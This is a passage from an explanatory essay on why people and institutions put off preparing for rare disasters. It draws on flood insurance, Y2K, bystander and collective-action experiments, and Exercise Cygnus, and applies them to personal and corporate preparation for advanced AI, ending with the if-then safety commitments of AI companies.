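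A run of dry years is very weak evidence that the danger of flooding was exaggerated, though it feels stronger. Suppose a homeowner thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. The chance of nine years without a flood is 91% if the yearly risk is 1%, and 99% if it is 0.1%. After nine dry years, the homeowner should still see a 48% chance that the higher figure is right, down from 50%. Gallagher found that people's behaviour fitted a model in which they forget older floods or never knew about them, and so give recent years too much weight.

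Renewal may also bring back the present bias and fear of regret that delayed the first purchase. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues suggested multi-year insurance contracts that stay with the property, which would give owners fewer chances to drop their coverage.

### When success looks like waste

Lapses are even harder to prevent when preparation works so well that nothing happens. The usual example is the year-2000 problem. Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would treat 2000 as 1900. In 1999 the US Department of Commerce estimated that American businesses and government would spend about $100 billion on fixing this. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was never much to prevent.

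The sceptics' best argument is that countries and small businesses that made few repairs also had few problems. The economist John Quiggin (2005) pointed to them and argued that many organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke. Defenders of the repairs reply that these places depended less on old, connected systems and benefited from software that others had already corrected. Some of the faults were real. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date changed, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome before anyone noticed.

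The quiet New Year doesn't show whether the repairs were needed, because both sides of the argument would have expected it. Faults that engineers found in tests beforehand are much better evidence, because they show what a particular system would have done if left unrepaired. It seems likely that banks and power companies needed their repairs and that much of the other spending was unnecessary, but nobody has a figure for either share.

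Anyone who prepares for a rare event can expect to hear the same argument later, and governments often hear it before they let their preparations lapse. It helps to decide at the start how to show that the preparation works, other than by pointing to the absence of a disaster. The owner of the gas valve can have it tested. A company that trains its staff to spot fraudulent messages can send fake ones and record how many people are fooled. Without such a record, whoever approves the next year's budget will see a cost and no result.

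### Choosing an arrangement

The evidence favours different arrangements for different jobs:

| Type of preparation | What to try first | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A one-off task, such as fitting a valve | An appointment or contract agreed now, with the work and payment later | Booking that takes more than a few minutes |
| A repeated task, such as renewing insurance | A default that continues until someone cancels it | A house move, a new job or an expired bank card |
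| A risk with no date, such as a slow loss of work | An outside date that is costly to miss, or a strong penalty | A commitment to the wrong plan |

People may need the most help with one-off tasks. In Bisin and Hyndman's experiment, students who seemed present-biased put off a single list longer than other students, but they were no slower when they had three lists. Perhaps a series of similar tasks prompts people to organise themselves. The finding is tentative because the researchers inferred who was present-biased from survey answers about traits such as conscientiousness.

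For repeated tasks, a default is better than a string of deadlines, which gave the worst results in the experiments. A family could set its insurance to renew automatically, schedule a yearly delivery of water, and add checking both to its list for any house move. Someone still has to check now and then that these arrangements suit the family, because people stay with a poor default as readily as with a good one.

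When a risk has no date, it is better to tie preparation to an outside deadline, such as the start of a course with limited places and a non-refundable deposit. If there is none, the next best option is a large enough penalty that someone else controls.

Someone who has good reason to wait can also commit now, by tying the commitment to the trigger. The owner of the unstable slope could sign a contract that obliges the builder to start, and the owner to pay, if the geologist finds that the slope is moving. The owner would keep the benefit of waiting for the report without having to rely on themselves to act on it.

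## One person's preparation plan for AI

People who want to prepare for AI often want to protect themselves from effects such as losing a job or having criminals empty their bank account, and also to make a disaster less likely for everyone. A letter to a member of Congress might help a little with the second aim, but it won't replace lost income, so someone with both aims needs at least one action for each.

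*When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that private preparation helps only in disasters that are severe but survivable, such as a cyberattack or a pandemic that someone caused with AI's help. A bunker would be useless if AI killed everyone and unnecessary if life carried on as normal. The post recommends spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds preparing for such disasters, then going back to helping prevent the worst outcomes.

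### What the advisers recommend

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests several preparations in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Todd advises people to get to know others who follow AI closely, save a lot before wages fall, and consider long-term debt at a fixed rate. He also suggests having a safe place to live outside the cities and citizenship of a country likely to control the wealth from AI, such as the United States.

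Todd discussed this advice in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025). He accepted that people may end up dead or fabulously rich whatever they do, but said they should plan for the cases where their choices matter. For work, he recommended skills either very close to AI, such as deploying it, or far from it, such as managing people. He admitted that he wasn't moving to the United States himself because it was too great a sacrifice, and that he might regret this decision.

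*What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026) applies a stricter test by requiring each step to be worth taking even if nothing dramatic happens for 15 years. An emergency fund passes easily, but emigrating to share in another country's AI wealth probably doesn't, unless the person would like to live there anyway. The essay also recommends keeping commitments light, which is hard to reconcile with taking on more debt. A large mortgage might turn out well in an AI boom, but only for someone who can keep up the payments until then.

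Another guide, *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan*, recommends writing a plan now and carrying it out only if it becomes necessary. This could be deliberate waiting, but the guide leaves readers to judge when to act. A reader who adds no trigger could easily keep putting off action, even with a very good plan.

The advisers suggest working on AI safety, giving money, and taking political action to reduce the risk to everyone. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* lists informed voting, commenting on proposed regulations, supporting independent technical expertise in government, and pressing companies to be open about risky uses of AI. Readers have to set their own dates for these steps. All these guides base their advice on forecasts, and none reports testing it.

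### Whether savings would keep their value

The advisers disagree most about money. In *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, John-Clark Levin (2026) tells readers to "take the Italy trip". He argues that if AI goes well, they will be so much richer that today's savings will add little to their lives, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. He concludes that people in their thirties or younger are usually better off spending a dollar now than after 2050.

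One reader replied that $1,000 invested today might become $1,000,000 by 2040, when there could be much better things to buy. Levin doubted that most people can find investments with an expected return anywhere near that high. Todd's view is closer to the reader's. He thinks returns could be very high because capital will be scarce while companies build the machines AI needs, and that money may later buy things nobody can buy today, such as extra decades of healthy life. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also expects owning capital to become more important, but doesn't treat poverty as the main danger, because governments could share out the wealth AI produces.

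*How much money should we be saving for retirement* proposes, as a compromise, that a person estimate the chance that transformative AI will *not* arrive before she retires, and save that fraction of what she would otherwise have saved. Someone who would normally save 10% of her pay, and who thinks the chance is 60%, would save 6%. The post makes an exception for people whose jobs AI may soon take over, and recommends that they save more.

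Most of this dispute is about money for the 2050s. People disagree much less about keeping a few months' expenses in the bank, and Levin himself endorsed emergency savings when a reader raised the subject. An office worker can therefore start building a reserve without knowing who is right about the 2050s.

### What workers say about retraining, and what they do

Jobs for the Future's *AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey of more than 3,000 Americans. In it, 47% of workers said they needed new skills because of AI, and 29% said they needed them within a year. Only 11% said they were changing career paths because of AI, and another 12% planned to do so soon. Even the 11% may overstate how many had acted, because the survey's chart describes this group as having "already changed plans", and people can change their plans without acting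 on them.

Among the 37% of survey respondents who wanted to become more familiar with AI tools, 62% planned to experiment on their own and 53% to watch YouTube tutorials or take informal courses. Only 16% planned to pay for a college course, which is about 6% of the whole sample. The main obstacles were lack of time (37%), cost (33%) and difficulty finding reliable information (30%). The researchers deliberately included extra people from some groups, such as those without a four-year degree, so these figures may not match the country as a whole.

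Some workers may not have trained for AI because no course was available to them. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports a poll in which 86% of respondents said they would take free training. But there was no large federal programme for them to join, and Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, found that a significant share of employers were not yet offering AI training.

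According to Cedefop (2024), the European Union's agency for vocational training, 61% of European workers thought it likely that they would need new knowledge and skills for AI within five years, but only 15% had taken any AI training in the past year. This gap doesn't prove that workers are putting off training, because the two figures cover different periods. If a different 15% trained each year, 75% would have done so after five years. Some people probably train repeatedly while others never start, but a single survey can't show how many.

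Workers who fear for their jobs may be more willing to train, but there is some evidence that they don't train more. Innocenti and Golin, in *Human capital investment and perceived automation risks*, surveyed workers in 16 countries and found that those who feared automation more had stronger intentions to train. In an experiment by Philipp Lergetporer and colleagues, telling people how easily machines could do their job raised willingness to train by five percentage points among those in the most automatable occupations. But *How Do Workers React to Increased Job Loss Fears?*, which studied what workers did, found that greater fear led them to change jobs and occupations more often but not to train more.

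So fear may produce intentions to train that people don't carry out, although changing jobs can be a good response to a threat. Jansen, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Why are employees most susceptible to automation least likely to retrain?*, looked for another explanation in data on 1,719 Dutch employees. Differences in intentions and in access to education and a supportive workplace explained why those at high risk learned less, but differences in how threatened people felt did not. Similarly, in the Tainan earthquake survey, self-efficacy and obstacles mattered more than perceived risk.

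Nobody seems to have checked whether workers who say they plan to retrain because of AI go on to enroll in a course. German households carried out about a quarter of their plans to prepare for floods, but that is at best a rough guide to how many workers will follow through.

### Whether retraining pays

A worker should also ask whether a course would help. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, analysed about 23 million records from 2017 to 2023 from the main American programme for people who need work. Only about 5% of participants received any retraining. Where the records were good enough to tell, 45% of participants returned to their previous industry and 27% to their previous occupation.

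Jacobs and Canedy scored each person's change in circumstances from −1 to 1, based half on wages and half on whether the new job was less routine. The median was 0.01, so the typical participant was hardly better off. Any gains came mostly from higher wages, and some of those may be a rebound, since people who enter the programme after an unusually bad spell tend to earn more afterwards anyway. The actual results are probably worse, because the score leaves out people who never found another job. Apprenticeships had the best results, though the people who get onto them might have done well anyway.

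*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, reports better results for training itself. It estimates that for workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–2024, mainly because people moved into less exposed occupations. The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because Jacobs and Canedy average over a programme in which few people trained, and they measure routine work, which is a poor guide to what AI can do.

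Neither paper is about people with steady office jobs, and about 84% of the participants in Jacobs and Canedy's data were unemployed when they joined. But the results suggest asking employers what they would hire for before choosing a course, taking any training that an employer will help provide, and being wary of a course that leads back to the same kind of work.

### A plan for one office worker

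Suppose an administrator in the accounts department of an American company earns $70,000 a year, spends $4,000 a month and has almost no savings. She thinks AI may take over her job within a few years, and she also worries about people losing control of it. She is responsible for every row of this plan:

| Action | Date | Cost | Cue | Check of completion | Likeliest drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
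| Set up an automatic transfer of 5% of pay into a separate savings account | Sunday 6 December 2026, with the first transfer on payday in January | $292 a month ($3,500 a year) | If I have finished breakfast on Sunday, then I will open the bank's app | The app shows the transfer; the balance reaches $12,000 in mid-2030 | She changes banks and never restarts it, or spends the reserve on a holiday |
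| Book an eight-week evening course in handling workplace disputes | Book by Friday 11 December; classes run from 26 January to 16 March 2027 | $600, part of it a non-refundable deposit | If I sit down to lunch on Thursday, then I will fill in the booking form | A receipt, then a certificate | She compares courses until the places have gone |
| Email her member of Congress to ask for compulsory reporting of serious AI incidents | Tuesday 12 January 2027 | 30 minutes | If I sit down on the train home that Tuesday, then I will write and send it | The message is in her sent folder | She keeps reading about AI policy so as to get the wording right |
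| Review the plan and its triggers | Saturday 5 June and Saturday 4 December 2027 | An hour each time | If the calendar alarm rings at ten, then I will open the plan | The plan has new figures and the date of the next review | She skips a busy weekend and sets no new date |

She has to decide on the transfer only once, and she doesn't feel the cost until January. The plan's main weakness is that her savings grow slowly. At $3,500 a year, she needs about three and a half years to save $12,000, which is three months of her spending. If she lost her job at the end of 2027, she would have $3,500, less than one month's spending.

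The triggers partly make up for this:

- If the company announces job cuts in her department, or leaves two vacancies there unfilled, she doubles the transfer to 10% of pay and applies for three jobs within a month.
- If her employer offers paid training for a different role, she applies within a week.
- If the balance reaches $12,000, she decides that day whether the transfer should go to her retirement or to a charity.

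She acts on a trigger when it happens and uses the reviews to catch any she has missed. If she doubled the transfer after one year, she would reach $12,000 about 2.2 years after starting, instead of 3.4.

She chose the course because Levin and Todd both expect work that depends on human relationships to keep its value longer than most work. They could be wrong, but the course would be useful even in an office where AI changed very little. Before paying the deposit, she asks two employers whether they would value it, since classes would start before she could ask ten.

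Nothing in the table protects her from misuse of AI. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* recommends a password manager, hardware security keys and checking urgent requests through a second channel, and Levin suggests copying irreplaceable files to an offline drive. She could add one of these at the June review. Adding all of them now would give her more to plan and more reasons to put off the transfer.

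### The vague version

Before she wrote the table, her plan was "I should save more, learn some AI skills, get involved and keep an eye on things." This plan covers the same four areas as the table, but she could sincerely repeat it every month for years without doing any of it.

It fails the five-question test at almost every point. Saving an extra $10 would count as saving more. "Learn some AI skills" could mean an evening of YouTube or a two-year degree, so she can't budget for it. Experimenting with AI tools, the most popular choice in the Jobs for the Future survey, may teach her a lot, but it has no end point. "Get involved" doesn't specify an action or anyone to contact. The problem with keeping an eye on things is the hardest to notice, because she reads the news every day and it feels like preparing. She wouldn't know from the news when to double her savings, because she hasn't decided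 what news would be bad enough.

### Objections to planning at all

Some people think saving is pointless if AI may soon kill everyone. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show that a risk of extinction makes it reasonable to favour the present. In their model, a purely selfish person treats extinction exactly like her own death, since either would stop her from enjoying her savings. If the chance of extinction is *M* each year, she weights a benefit *t* years away by (1 − *M*)ᵗ, before allowing for ordinary mortality.

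This matters more the longer she has to wait. With a 2% chance each year, money she needs in three and a half years keeps 93% of its weight, while money she needs in 30 years keeps 55%. With a 10% chance each year, the figures are 69% and 4%. So someone very pessimistic has a good reason to cut back on retirement saving, but a much weaker reason to go without an emergency reserve, which she may need next year. The same calculation applies to people who expect AI to make everyone rich, if *M* is the yearly chance that money stops mattering.

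Planning might also make people anxious. Miele (2024), in *The Mental Health and Labor Market Effects of Anticipating Job Loss*, found that British workers became significantly more distressed when they began to expect to lose their jobs. A plan that makes someone think about redundancy every day could cause similar distress. But Kohlrausch and Rasner (2014), in *Workplace training in Germany and its impact on subjective job security*, followed workers over time and found that they felt more secure after training at work, in both the short and long term. Some of that security may have come from their employer's willingness to invest in them, so an evening course might not have the same effect.

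The administrator already expects she may lose her job, so the plan adds little bad news. It may even give her less to think about, since two reviews a year and a few triggers replace an open-ended duty to worry. Todd similarly suggests picking about five good sources of AI news and reading them at set times. If the reviews keep her awake, she could ask a friend to check the triggers.

The objection that one person's civic action changes little is mostly correct. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* offers no evidence of how much a vote or a public comment achieves. Suppose, for illustration, that her email has a one in ten million chance of bringing about a rule that saves each of 340 million Americans $100. The email is then worth $3,400 on average to the country and a thousandth of a cent to her. If the true chance is a thousand times smaller, it is worth $3.40 to the country, and she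 might do more good by giving half an hour's pay to charity. On either figure, the email is a waste of time as a way of protecting herself, so she shouldn't count it as preparation for losing her job. She has a reason to send it only if she cares what happens to other people.

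## Risks shared by a group

The administrator's email to Congress might help the country but would do almost nothing for her. If people consider only what they themselves would gain or lose by writing, nobody writes, even though none of them is procrastinating.

Suppose ten households on a low-lying street could share a flood pump that costs $5,000 and would save each of them $2,000 in expected damage. Together they would gain $15,000 after paying for the pump, but a household that bought it alone would lose $3,000. None of the households has any present bias, and all of them would vote for the pump at a meeting, but nobody calls one. No household has failed to do anything it meant to do, but the group is drifting, because its members accept the risk and have never decided as a group to wait.

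The households may face obstacles besides money. They may see that nobody else is worried and conclude that a flood is unlikely. Whoever organises the pump will spend several evenings on it and may get little thanks, since people soon forget a flood that does no damage.

### Reading other people's calm as evidence

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment on how people react to a possible emergency when others are present. According to a textbook hosted by CNM, a community college in New Mexico, participants sat in a small room filling in a questionnaire. After a few minutes the researchers let smoke in through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it thickened and filled the room.

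Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. If three strangers sitting together had each acted as they would have alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did so in only 38% of them. When the other two people were actors who ignored the smoke, 10% of the real participants reported it. The samples were small (eight groups of strangers and ten people with actors), but the gap between 98% and 38% is hard to explain by chance.

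FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter in an open textbook, gives two explanations for results like these. People feel less responsible when others could act (diffusion of responsibility), and they take their cue from how others behave (social inhibition). The second seems more important here, because the smoke threatened the participants themselves. Those who stayed said afterwards that they thought it was steam, smog or vapour from the air conditioning. Each could see two other people calmly filling in a form, and didn't know that those two might be just as uneasy and watching them for cues.

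Peter Fischer and colleagues found in a 2011 meta-analysis that bystanders inhibit each other less when an emergency is plainly dangerous. The danger from slow risks is usually ambiguous, so other people's calm may delay preparation for a flood that might come in the next thirty years more than it delays a response to water already in the street.

### Whether AI will have a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, based an argument about AI on this experiment in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). He thinks the students feared looking foolish more than wasting effort. A fire alarm lets people walk out without embarrassment, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. It does this even though, according to a passage quoted in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under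 a door, and Yudkowsky couldn't remember one that had signalled a real fire.

Yudkowsky argued that no event will convince all experts at once that advanced AI is close, because even the people building a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists some milestones that people once proposed as signals, such as playing chess or Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI has reached all of them, and none led to general agreement that human-level AI was close.

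The surge of public concern in autumn 2026 counts against part of this argument, because people seem to have lost much of their embarrassment without any single event that everyone accepted as the alarm. Most Americans now tell pollsters they are worried, and newspapers print the results, so a worried person can easily find out that others are worried too. The students in the smoke had no such information. Governments have also signed the letter on human control, so it is hard to claim that only eccentrics take the subject seriously.

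Despite the surge, Yudkowsky has so far been right that people wouldn't agree on when to act, though he was probably too pessimistic about whether they would speak up. Informed people such as Ord and Kapoor still disagree about how soon AI will transform society. People who hear a fire alarm also know to leave the building, but the news of 2026 has brought no comparable agreement about what to do about AI.

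### Leaving the cost to others

People who are sure of the danger may still not pay to prevent it. Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this in 2008 with groups of six students. Each student had €40 and played ten rounds, paying €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund each time. The target was €120, so a fair share was €20 each. If the fund reached the target by the end, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, all six risked losing it, with a probability the researchers had announced at the start.

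| Chance of losing the savings | Each keeps if all pay a fair share | Each keeps on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at 10% were sensible, since the students kept more on average by taking the risk. At 90%, half the groups still failed, even though everyone would have been five times better off if they had all paid than if nobody had. A student who suspects that the others won't pay enough has a good reason to stop paying, because money in a fund that misses its target is wasted. Enough such suspicion can make a group fail even when everyone in it wants to succeed.

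*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment that varied how precisely groups knew how many chips they had to buy to avoid a loss. The 500 students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to every player. If the group bought too few, each player lost €15. The target averaged 150 chips, so even a group that bought all 100 cheap chips needed about 50 expensive ones.

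Suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 140 and 160. Within that range, each extra chip cuts the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, which is worth €0.75 to a player who stands to lose €15. Each chip also pays every player €0.05, so the buyer gets €0.80 for her €1. The other nine players get the same amount, so the chip is worth €8 to the group, but she is better off not buying it. A purely selfish player would buy a chip only if 15/*R* + 0.05 is at least 1, where *R* is the width of the range, which means *R* can be at most about 15.8.

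| Where the target lies | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Value to the group | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | €150.50 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | €15.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | €8.00 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | €5.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | €2.00 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

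Cooperation collapsed between a range of 10 and a range of 20, almost exactly where the formula predicts. At the wider ranges the students gave more than the theory predicts, so they weren't purely selfish, but they still didn't give enough. Their promises also became less reliable as the target became vaguer.

This suggests that better forecasts could help groups cooperate, if they arrive in time. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, using a game much like Milinski's. When groups knew that the target was $120, 90% raised that much. When they knew only that it was between $0 and $240, 30% did. Other groups started with the wide range but got an unexpected warning halfway through. After a vague warning that the target was between $84 and $156, 40% raised $120. After a more precise one that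 it was between $108 and $132, 70% did. With ten groups in each condition, even the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance.

A real warning may also bring worse news than people expected. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, the same three researchers had 750 people play in groups of five. Some groups began with a target of about 100 tokens and learned halfway through that it was really between 145 and 155. They gave much more after that, but only 36% reached 150. Even among groups that had known from the start that they needed exactly 150, only 64% reached it.

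### How far the games resemble AI

Losing control of AI resembles these games in that whoever takes precautions bears the burden, while everyone shares the benefit. The danger point is also very uncertain, since nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it. If Barrett and Dannenberg's result carries over, we should expect people to pledge generously but contribute less than they promised.

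AI looks harder than the game in other ways. The players agreed that the disaster was real and knew how much it would cost them, whereas people disagree about whether AI could escape human control at all. Someone who puts the chance at 10% may refuse to contribute to prevention for the same reason that Milinski's students refused. The players could also make up for each other's low contributions, because only the total counted. With AI, one careless developer might cause a disaster however careful the others are. And players who paid nothing only kept their money, while a company that pushes ahead may also take customers from its competitors.

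Shared risks from AI are easier to prepare for in at least two respects. A small number of companies in a few countries build the most advanced systems, and they can talk repeatedly and watch each other, unlike anonymous students who meet once. Some precautions also benefit the company that takes them. A company that stops criminals from stealing its models protects its own business, so it has a reason to act even if nobody else does.

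Unlike the students, governments can change the rules of the game. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It restricts trade with countries that stay out, which makes refusing to join costly however uncertain the danger is. Softer measures have helped in the laboratory when players knew the target. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which letting players announce pledges during the game greatly improved their chances of success. They also describe one by Milinski's team in which a halfway target helped modestly.

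### What voters reward

A government can solve the street's problem by taxing everyone and buying the pump. Whether it does depends partly on whether voters reward it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They allowed for lasting differences between counties and national swings in each election.

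Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points there, or one vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and planning for earthquakes, had no detectable effect on votes. In line with these incentives, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

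Healy and Malhotra estimated the effect of preparedness spending by looking at damage in later years. Counties where this spending had been 1% higher over the previous two election cycles suffered about 0.105% less damage. Nationwide, an extra 1% came to $6.7 million and prevented $49.4 million of damage in a single four-year cycle, or $7.37 per dollar spent. After allowing for interest and the gradual decay of things like levees, they estimated the total return at about $15 per dollar.

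People often quote the $15 without its wide margin of error. Healy and Malhotra's standard error implies a return of about $1.60 to $13 per dollar in the first cycle. The $15 is also an average, and they note that the next project would probably achieve less, because governments tend to do the most urgent ones first. Even the low end would justify spending more, though the case would be much less dramatic.

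The reason voters didn't respond is less clear. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain it, because preparedness spending in the year before an election won no more votes than earlier spending. Voters also didn't reward especially large projects, or projects that began and ended within one president's term. They rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, and hardly any preparedness money goes to individuals. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they couldn't check whether voters had heard of the preparedness projects.

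Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, think that voters favour preventing disasters over relief afterwards. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% said the government should put prevention first, and 20% said relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people who distrust the government also chose prevention. Respondents mostly kept their views after hearing arguments for the other side, and they favoured hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention. Actual ballot measures to fund prevention passed as often as other measures.

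The two studies are compatible, because Gilens and colleagues told people what the imaginary governors had spent, whereas real voters have to find out for themselves, and a new drainage channel rarely makes the news. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that state legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. If so, a politician who prepares without telling voters gets no reward and concludes that preparation doesn't win votes.

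Publicity may not be enough if interest fades. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government began a project to improve the levees around New Orleans. Healy and Malhotra report that the completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008. The project was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The questions weren't identical, but the drop is too large for the difference in wording to explain all of it.

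### Exercise Cygnus

Three years before Covid-19 appeared, the British government had accepted the risk of a severe flu pandemic and was rehearsing for one. According to the official *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017), more than 950 people took part from 18 to 20 October 2016, including officials from 13 government departments, the health services of England and Wales, eight local emergency planning groups and six prisons.

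The exercise's final report also concluded that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It set out four main findings and 22 detailed lessons. With this written list of what was wrong, the government had got much further than most drifting households do.

To act on the lessons, the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board and ran a preparedness programme, while departments dealt with other lessons as part of their ordinary business. This work produced some results, including draft legislation that became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. But from late 2018 the government moved officials to planning for a departure from the European Union without a deal, and much of the pandemic work stopped or slowed. The departure, unlike a pandemic, had a date, so it could take priority without anyone deciding that pandemics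 no longer mattered. Work on some of the lessons was still unfinished when the virus arrived.

Few outsiders were in a position to complain. Peters's article *Lloyd*, in the local government magazine The MJ, reports evidence that the government had kept the lessons secret from local councils, which would have had to act on many of them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later published a document from June 2020, during the pandemic, in which officials matched each of the 22 lessons with work done since the exercise. This is a weak test, since a department can hold meetings about a problem for years without solving it. The government published the full Cygnus report only on 20 October 2020, exactly four years after the exercise ended, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Exercise Cygnus* (2021).

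The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 Full Report* (July 2024), has a section headed "A lack of action" in its chapter on learning from exercises. The chair, Baroness Hallett, concluded that the planning had failed the citizens of all four nations of the United Kingdom. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that people in Britain and abroad had widely believed the country was among the best prepared in the world. That belief may have had the same effect as the calm faces in the smoke-filled room, since each organisation could assume that the others were ready.

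Finishing all 22 lessons could still have left the country badly exposed, however. BBC's *UK 'failed citizens' with flawed pandemic plans* summarises the Inquiry's view that the country had planned for the wrong pandemic, a mild one in which the virus couldn't be stopped from spreading. The plans included little about how to stop a virus from spreading, so the government turned to untested lockdowns. The Inquiry partly blamed groupthink among scientists and too little challenge from ministers.

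### Owners, budgets and public reports

The street could solve its problem with one meeting. The households would agree that each will pay $500 if all ten do, that the woman at number 4 will buy the pump by 1 March, and that she will demonstrate it at the spring street party. No household would risk paying alone, and everyone would know whom to ask if there was no pump in April. Governments can likewise name who is responsible, set aside money in the budget and report publicly, although the evidence for each measure is indirect.

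The best evidence for making one person responsible for a task comes from an experiment that the psychologist Thomas Moriarty ran on a beach near New York in 1975. An actor left a radio on a blanket and walked away, and a second actor stole it. When the first actor had asked a neighbouring sunbather to watch the radio, 95% of the sunbathers tried to stop the thief, compared with 20% when he had only made small talk. A brief request was enough there, but the sunbathers had to pay attention for only a few minutes. An official may have to push for years against people with other priorities, and may change jobs in the meantime. It is therefore probably safer to assign a lesson to a post than to a person, and to give whoever holds the post the authority to carry it out.

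A separate budget line makes it harder to move staff and money away without anyone noticing. It might not have saved the Cygnus work, since ministers can override a budget, but they would have had to decide to do so. The money is easiest to get just after a disaster elsewhere. In 2006, the year after Katrina, Californians approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control with 64% of the vote, although experts had warned about the levees well before the hurricane. The vote shows that people will commit money while a danger is fresh in their minds, but it doesn't show that earmarked money gets the levees built.

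Public reporting has a longer record. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies and lists its open recommendations online, has usually found that agencies carry out roughly three-quarters of them within four years. There is no comparison group, and auditors may prefer to recommend things that agencies will accept, so this rate can't be credited entirely to publicity. The Covid-19 Inquiry is trying something similar, and gave the four governments six months to respond to its ten recommendations. The Inquiry's *About this module* records that Hallett commented on their responses on 17 January 2025, a day before the six months were up. According to the Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief*, each recommendation has its own time frame, and the Inquiry will monitor progress for as long as it exists. Replying on time is much easier than reforming a system,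 and someone else will have to keep checking after the Inquiry closes.

These reports work best if they show whether a problem has been fixed, rather than how much work has been done on it. For a lesson about hospital capacity, that could mean running another exercise in which the hospitals have to find the beds. The Inquiry also wants governments to use red teams, outsiders whose job is to challenge a plan and its assumptions. Red teams can find that a plan is wrong even when it has an owner and a budget, and progress reports show it is being carried out well.

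## How AI companies and governments are preparing

Several companies that build advanced AI accept that a disaster is possible and have written plans for dealing with it, as the British government did after Exercise Cygnus. Many of these plans are public, so outsiders can apply the five-question test to them.

### If-then commitments

Most of the companies' plans rest on an idea that Holden Karnofsky described in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A company names a dangerous capability in advance and the safeguards it must have in place if a model turns out to have it. For example, the company might promise that if a model can talk an untrained person through making a biological weapon, the company won't release the model until it has blocked such help and made the model hard to steal. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities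 for AI* (2024), Karnofsky proposed six capabilities that might deserve such a promise. He joined Anthropic soon afterwards.

Under this approach, a company deliberately waits to act until a trigger is met. It avoids paying for safeguards against a danger that may never appear, and people who disagree about how soon the danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. Companies call the documents containing these promises safety frameworks.

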